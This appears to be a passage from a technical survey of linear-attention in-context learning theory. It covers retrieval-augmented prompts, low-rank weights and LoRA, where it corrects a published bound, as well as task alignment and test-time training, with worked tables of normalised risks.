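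The closed-form loss in Proposition 3 shows how few retrieved examples it takes to increase the error. For d = 20, m = 100 and no label noise, the normalised risk is 0.174 without retrieval. One retrieved example that exactly copies the query lowers the risk to 0.144, but two copies raise it to 0.177 and ten raise it to 2.3, which is worse than always predicting zero. As the number of copies grows without limit, the risk approaches 325.

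Differences in training explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, for whom retrieved examples always helped over the range they tested. Suppose a model has learned W = I/(n + d + 1) from independent prompts and then receives n demonstrations from the retrieval model above. As n grows, the amplified signal makes its prediction tend to about κxᵀβ, which is κ times the correct answer. In the setting of Guo and colleagues, the retrieved examples are so close to the query that this factor is about d, which produces the d² in their floor.

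The loss function in Li and colleagues' appendix gives the risk for any W, so it also covers frozen weights. The normalised risks below are for d = 20, α = 0.2 and no noise, and each row uses weights trained for that row's prompt length.

| Demonstrations n | Independent | Retrieved, weights from independent prompts | Retrieved, weights from retrieved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
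| 10 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

With frozen weights, retrieval helps up to 22 demonstrations and hurts beyond that. The learned step for short prompts is small enough that the extra signal reduces the error. For long prompts, the step already recovers most of the signal, so amplifying it makes the prediction overshoot. Closer matches increase the overshoot. At α = 0.6 and n = 20, the frozen model has a risk of 13, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on retrieved prompts.

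The gain in the 2024 paper thus depends on training with retrieved prompts, although the model has very little to learn from them. The best W is a multiple of the identity in both cases, so training only needs to find a smaller step size. For n = 20 and α = 0.2, the step size shrinks from 1/41 to about 1/59. Guo and colleagues rescale by m/(m + n), which corrects for the number of examples but not for their closeness to the query. They mention that one could instead predict with the mean of the retrieved data, but they don't pursue this because they want a model that can still adapt to the whole range of tasks.

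### Tests on question answering

Guo and colleagues also let the label noise grow with distance from the query, because passages further down a search ranking are less likely to contain the answer. If the offset variance of the i-th retrieved example grows like i^q and its noise variance grows in proportion, the noise part of the error diverges for q above ½. If distant examples are instead more likely to carry a large but bounded amount of noise, the noise part diverges for q above 1.

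Oymak and his coauthors compared these predictions with the results of two retrieval-augmented language models, ATLAS and RAVEN, on the question-answering benchmarks Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each test used 1,000 random questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. To save memory, they searched only a random tenth of the Wikipedia index.

With between 4 and 40 items in the prompt, retrieved material gave higher accuracy than the same number of randomly chosen solved examples. Half of the retrieved items were solved questions from the training set, and half were Wikipedia passages. With solved questions alone, accuracy rose sharply, peaked near 20 examples on Natural Questions and near 10 on TriviaQA, and then fell. With passages alone, it rose more slowly but kept rising. With the total fixed at 10, 16 or 22 items, accuracy was highest at an intermediate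 share of solved questions. The best share varied with the model and dataset.

The rise and fall resembles the theory's prediction of an optimal number of retrieved examples, but it is weak evidence for the overshooting mechanism. In the linear theory with equally noisy examples, the optimum is around one when noise is small, far below 10 or 20. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to later examples being less relevant, because the small training set soon runs out of close matches, whereas Wikipedia has many more related passages. This is plausible, but they did not vary relevance separately from the number of examples, so longer prompts could also contribute. Additional passages may also have kept helping because ATLAS and RAVEN, unlike the frozen linear model, learned to use retrieved passages during training.

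## Low-rank weights and LoRA under a change of task

So far, W could be any d × d matrix. Practical transformers restrict its rank because they divide attention among heads with narrow key and query matrices. Engineers also often adapt a trained model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains only an added matrix of small rank r. Li and colleagues calculate how much error each restriction adds.

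### The best W of rank r

Suppose the key and query matrices each have r columns, so W_qW_kᵀ has rank at most r. The matrix in attention's PGD term is W̃ = cA + abᵀ, where A and a are blocks of W_qW_kᵀ. Since W̃ is the block [A a] multiplied by another matrix, its rank is also at most r. The prediction can therefore use at most r linear combinations of the d numbers in Xᵀy, so the model can estimate the task vector in at most r directions.

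Lemma 3 gives the lowest risk under this limit:

M − Σ_{i≤r} nλ_i² / ((n+1)λ_i + M),

where λ_1, λ_2, … are the eigenvalues of the fused covariance Σ in decreasing order. A short way to derive it is to complete the square in equation 34, the risk of an arbitrary W. With B = (n+1)Σ + MI and the unrestricted optimum W̄* = ΣB⁻¹, the risk becomes

lowest risk + n‖(W̄ − W̄*)B^(1/2)‖²,

where the double bars denote the root of the sum of squared entries. The task is now to approximate W̄*B^(1/2) by a matrix of rank r. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest one keeps the r largest singular values. These values are λ_i/√((n+1)λ_i + M), which increase with λ_i, so the best W keeps the r directions with the largest eigenvalues and treats them exactly as the full-rank solution would. Dropping direction i adds nλ_i²/((n+1)λ_i + M) to the risk.

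Li and colleagues give a longer proof. They fix an r-dimensional subspace, find the best symmetric W on it, and then show that the top eigenvectors span the best subspace. Their lemma assumes a symmetric W, but by the argument above, an asymmetric W could not do better.

Their experiment uses isotropic features, noiseless labels, and task variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/20, scaled to sum to 20, so the largest eigenvalue is 5.56. The table gives normalised risks for this spectrum, with isotropic tasks for comparison.

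| Rank r | n = 20 | Unlimited demonstrations | Isotropic tasks, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.51 |

With 20 demonstrations, the fifteen weakest directions together reduce the loss by only 0.13, because a single step can barely estimate them from so few examples. They matter more in long prompts, where a rank-5 model cannot bring the loss below 0.37. When the tasks are isotropic, every direction reduces the loss equally, so low rank raises it substantially at any prompt length.

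Li and colleagues trained linear attention at these four ranks, with the same design as in their other experiments, and the measured curves overlap with the theoretical ones.

### The printed bound for LoRA

For LoRA, they start with a W that is optimal for one task distribution. The tasks then change, so that Σ has new eigenvalues λ′_i but the same eigenvectors and the same trace M, still without label noise. A matrix of rank r can correct the weights in r directions. Equation 14 of the paper bounds the resulting risk by the minimum, over all sets I of at most r directions, of

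Σ_{i∉I} (λ_i + M)/(n + 1 + M/λ_i) + Σ_{i∈I} (λ′_i + M)/(n + 1 + M/λ′_i).

Each term is the error that remains in one direction when its weight suits its variance.

Li and colleagues first pretrain full-rank linear attention on isotropic tasks. They then switch to tasks whose variance halves from each direction to the next, again with a total variance of 20, and train only a rank-r addition to W_qW_kᵀ, with r up to 20. They report that the results match equation 14. They write that its right-hand side "returns the exact optimal risk of LoRA" because both covariances are diagonal.

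### Why the bound is wrong, and a corrected formula

Equation 14 uses the old eigenvalues for the directions outside I. The weights in those directions are still the old ones, but the model's errors are now on the new tasks, so the printed terms describe how well these weights performed on the old tasks.

The bound fails in a case with two directions, where n = 20, the old eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, the new eigenvalues are both 1, and r = 1. The old terms are 0.177 and 0.051, and each new term is 0.130. Refitting the first direction gives the smallest sum, 0.051 + 0.130 ≈ 0.18. But the lowest risk any W can reach on the new tasks is 2 × 0.130 = 0.26, so 0.18 cannot be an upper bound.

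The correct risk follows from completing the square again, this time for the new tasks. Write the old and new optimal weights in direction i as

w_i = λ_i/((n+1)λ_i + M) and w′_i = λ′_i/((n+1)λ′_i + M).

The lowest risk with a rank-r update is then

Σ_i (λ′_i + M)/(n + 1 + M/λ′_i) + Σ_{i∉I} n((n+1)λ′_i + M)(w_i − w′_i)².

The first sum runs over all directions and is the lowest possible risk on the new tasks. The second is the penalty for weights left unchanged, and I contains the r directions with the largest penalties. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this is the exact minimum over all rank-r updates, including those that do not share the eigenvectors of Σ.

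In the two-direction case, the penalties are 0.002 for the first direction and 0.168 for the second. LoRA should therefore refit the second, which gives a risk of 0.262. Equation 14 instead selects the first, which would give a risk of 0.43.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) independently supports the correction. Its Lemma 7 gives the risk of linear attention fitted to one task covariance and tested under another. After a change of notation, the formula is equation 34 with the old weights and the new covariance, which is the starting point here.

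The next table applies both formulas to the paper's own LoRA experiment at n = 20.

| Rank r of the update | Equation 14 as printed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The printed value is too high at small ranks and too low at large ones. No linear attention model can get below 0.23 on these tasks, so trained models cannot have matched 0.15. Li and colleagues most likely plotted a different expression from the one they printed, which would explain the reported agreement. They print the same equation in the NeurIPS proceedings and again claim it is exact. Their caveat that the retrieval analysis is not fully formal also covers LoRA.

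The error does not affect Lemma 3, and the idea behind the bound is also right: LoRA refits r directions and leaves the others with their old weights. Only the loss attributed to the unchanged directions needs correcting.

### What a low-rank update has to fix

After isotropic pretraining, every direction has a weight of 1/41, or about 0.024. The strongest new direction has a variance of 10 and needs a weight of 0.043. The weakest directions have almost no variance and need a weight near zero, because any larger weight only adds noise to the prediction. The fourth and fifth directions have variances close to one, so their old weights are almost right.

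The best update therefore corrects the two strongest directions first and uses its remaining rank to set the weakest ones to zero. This uses rank inefficiently, since a matrix trained from scratch starts with zeros where they are needed. At rank 5, a matrix trained from scratch on the new tasks would reach 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the pretrained weights plus an update of the same rank. At rank 1, the pretrained weights are the better start, with 0.43 compared with 0.57 from scratch.

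Adaptation also makes the model worse at its original tasks. A rank-1 update raises the normalised risk on isotropic tasks only from 0.51 to 0.53, but a full refit raises it to 0.87. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies this kind of degradation in linear attention, measuring the error on a task with and without demonstrations. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) drops the assumption of unlimited data. It analyses pretraining on a large dataset followed by LoRA on a smaller one, and considers the test error on both.

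### Task changes when pretraining data is limited

Without adaptation, a model's error on new tasks depends on how well they align with the old ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives this error in the high-dimensional limit, for any pair of task covariances and a finite amount of pretraining data. One part of the error depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other part weights the test variance in each direction, most heavily where the pretraining tasks varied least. After isotropic pretraining, the weight is the same in every direction, which is why the risk in the LoRA experiment is 0.51 on both the old and the new tasks before any update.

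This second part also predicted the errors of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured error across many test distributions. A much simpler measure, the average test variance divided by the pretraining variance, reached 0.96. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that alignment matters in nonlinear models than that the exact formula is needed.

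With unlimited data, the best pretraining tasks are those of the test distribution. But Letey and colleagues found that when pretraining covers few distinct tasks, it can be better to concentrate them on fewer directions than the test tasks occupy, because the model learns these directions well instead of learning all directions poorly. The advantage weakens as the number of distinct tasks grows. When the pretraining and test distributions are badly aligned, adding pretraining tasks can increase the test error.

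Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study low-rank tasks instead of low-rank weights. All their training tasks lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the features. They found that linear attention learns to compute the one-step estimate and then project it onto this subspace, although the architecture does not require this.

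The model can learn this only from imperfect prompts. If every training prompt revealed its task vector exactly, the data would not determine W outside the subspace, and the result would depend on the random initial weights. Prompts of finite length always contain some noise outside the subspace, so training pushes the weights there towards zero. In equation 34, the term nM tr(W̄W̄ᵀ) has the same effect.

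Lu and colleagues found that a model handles new tasks as well as trained ones once it has seen d distinct tasks. With long training prompts, Takanami and colleagues found a similar sharp transition for tasks in a subspace, but at the dimension of the subspace instead of d. However, a model that specialises in a smaller subspace does worse on unrestricted tasks. Their main example has half as many training tasks as feature dimensions and four test demonstrations per dimension. With these settings, by their formulas, shrinking the subspace from half of the dimensions to a tenth lowers the error inside it from 0.15 to 0.03 but raises the error on unrestricted tasks from 0.73 to 0.96, close to that of always predicting zero.

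The derivation uses the replica method, a statistical physics technique with a non-rigorous step, but simulations closely match its results. Softmax attention also did better on tasks from smaller subspaces, though without a sharp transition.

### Updating on the prompt's own demonstrations

LoRA adapts a model to a new distribution of tasks. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, adapt it to a single task instead. In this paper from Oymak's group, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, the model receives n + k solved examples of one task. It keeps n as demonstrations and uses the other k as practice queries. One gradient step on the squared errors for these queries changes W by

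2η X_kᵀ(y_k − X_kWu)uᵀ,

where η is the step size, X_k and y_k hold the practice examples, and u is the vector Xᵀy for the n demonstrations. This is a column multiplied by a row, so it is an update of rank one.

For isotropic pretraining, noiseless labels and large d, they prove that the best step size lowers the normalised risk by about

(k/(k+d)) · (d/(n+d))³.

With n = k = d, the risk falls from 0.50 to 0.44, and to 0.375 with unlimited practice examples. A single task corresponds to a Σ′ with only one non-zero eigenvalue, and for n = d the corrected LoRA formula gives a risk of 0.25 after the best possible rank-one update. Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the other d − 1 directions, where the old weights still add noise. Starting from W = 0 avoids that noise, which fits Gozeten and colleagues' finding that zero weights become the better starting point once k is large enough.

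A longer prompt can increase the updated model's risk. With k = 100d, the formula gives a risk of 0.17 at n = 0.1d, 0.39 at n = 0.73d and 0.19 at n = 4d. With few demonstrations and many practice examples, the update mostly stores the task in the weights, and the model depends little on the prompt.

The k practice examples could instead be added to the prompt. For n = k = d, a model trained for prompts of length 2d would reach 0.33, compared with 0.44 after the gradient step. A model with weights still tuned to length d would stay at 0.50. On isotropic tasks, the update therefore helps a model that cannot be retrained for longer prompts, but it is not the most efficient use of the examples.

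The stronger practical reason to use test-time training is that it reduces the computation needed for later predictions. Gozeten and colleagues also tested the method on TabPFN, a transformer that takes a table's labelled rows as its prompt and classifies the rest. After test-time training, it needed three to five times fewer labelled rows to reach the same performance. The shorter prompt makes each later prediction take considerably less computation, because the computation in softmax attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.
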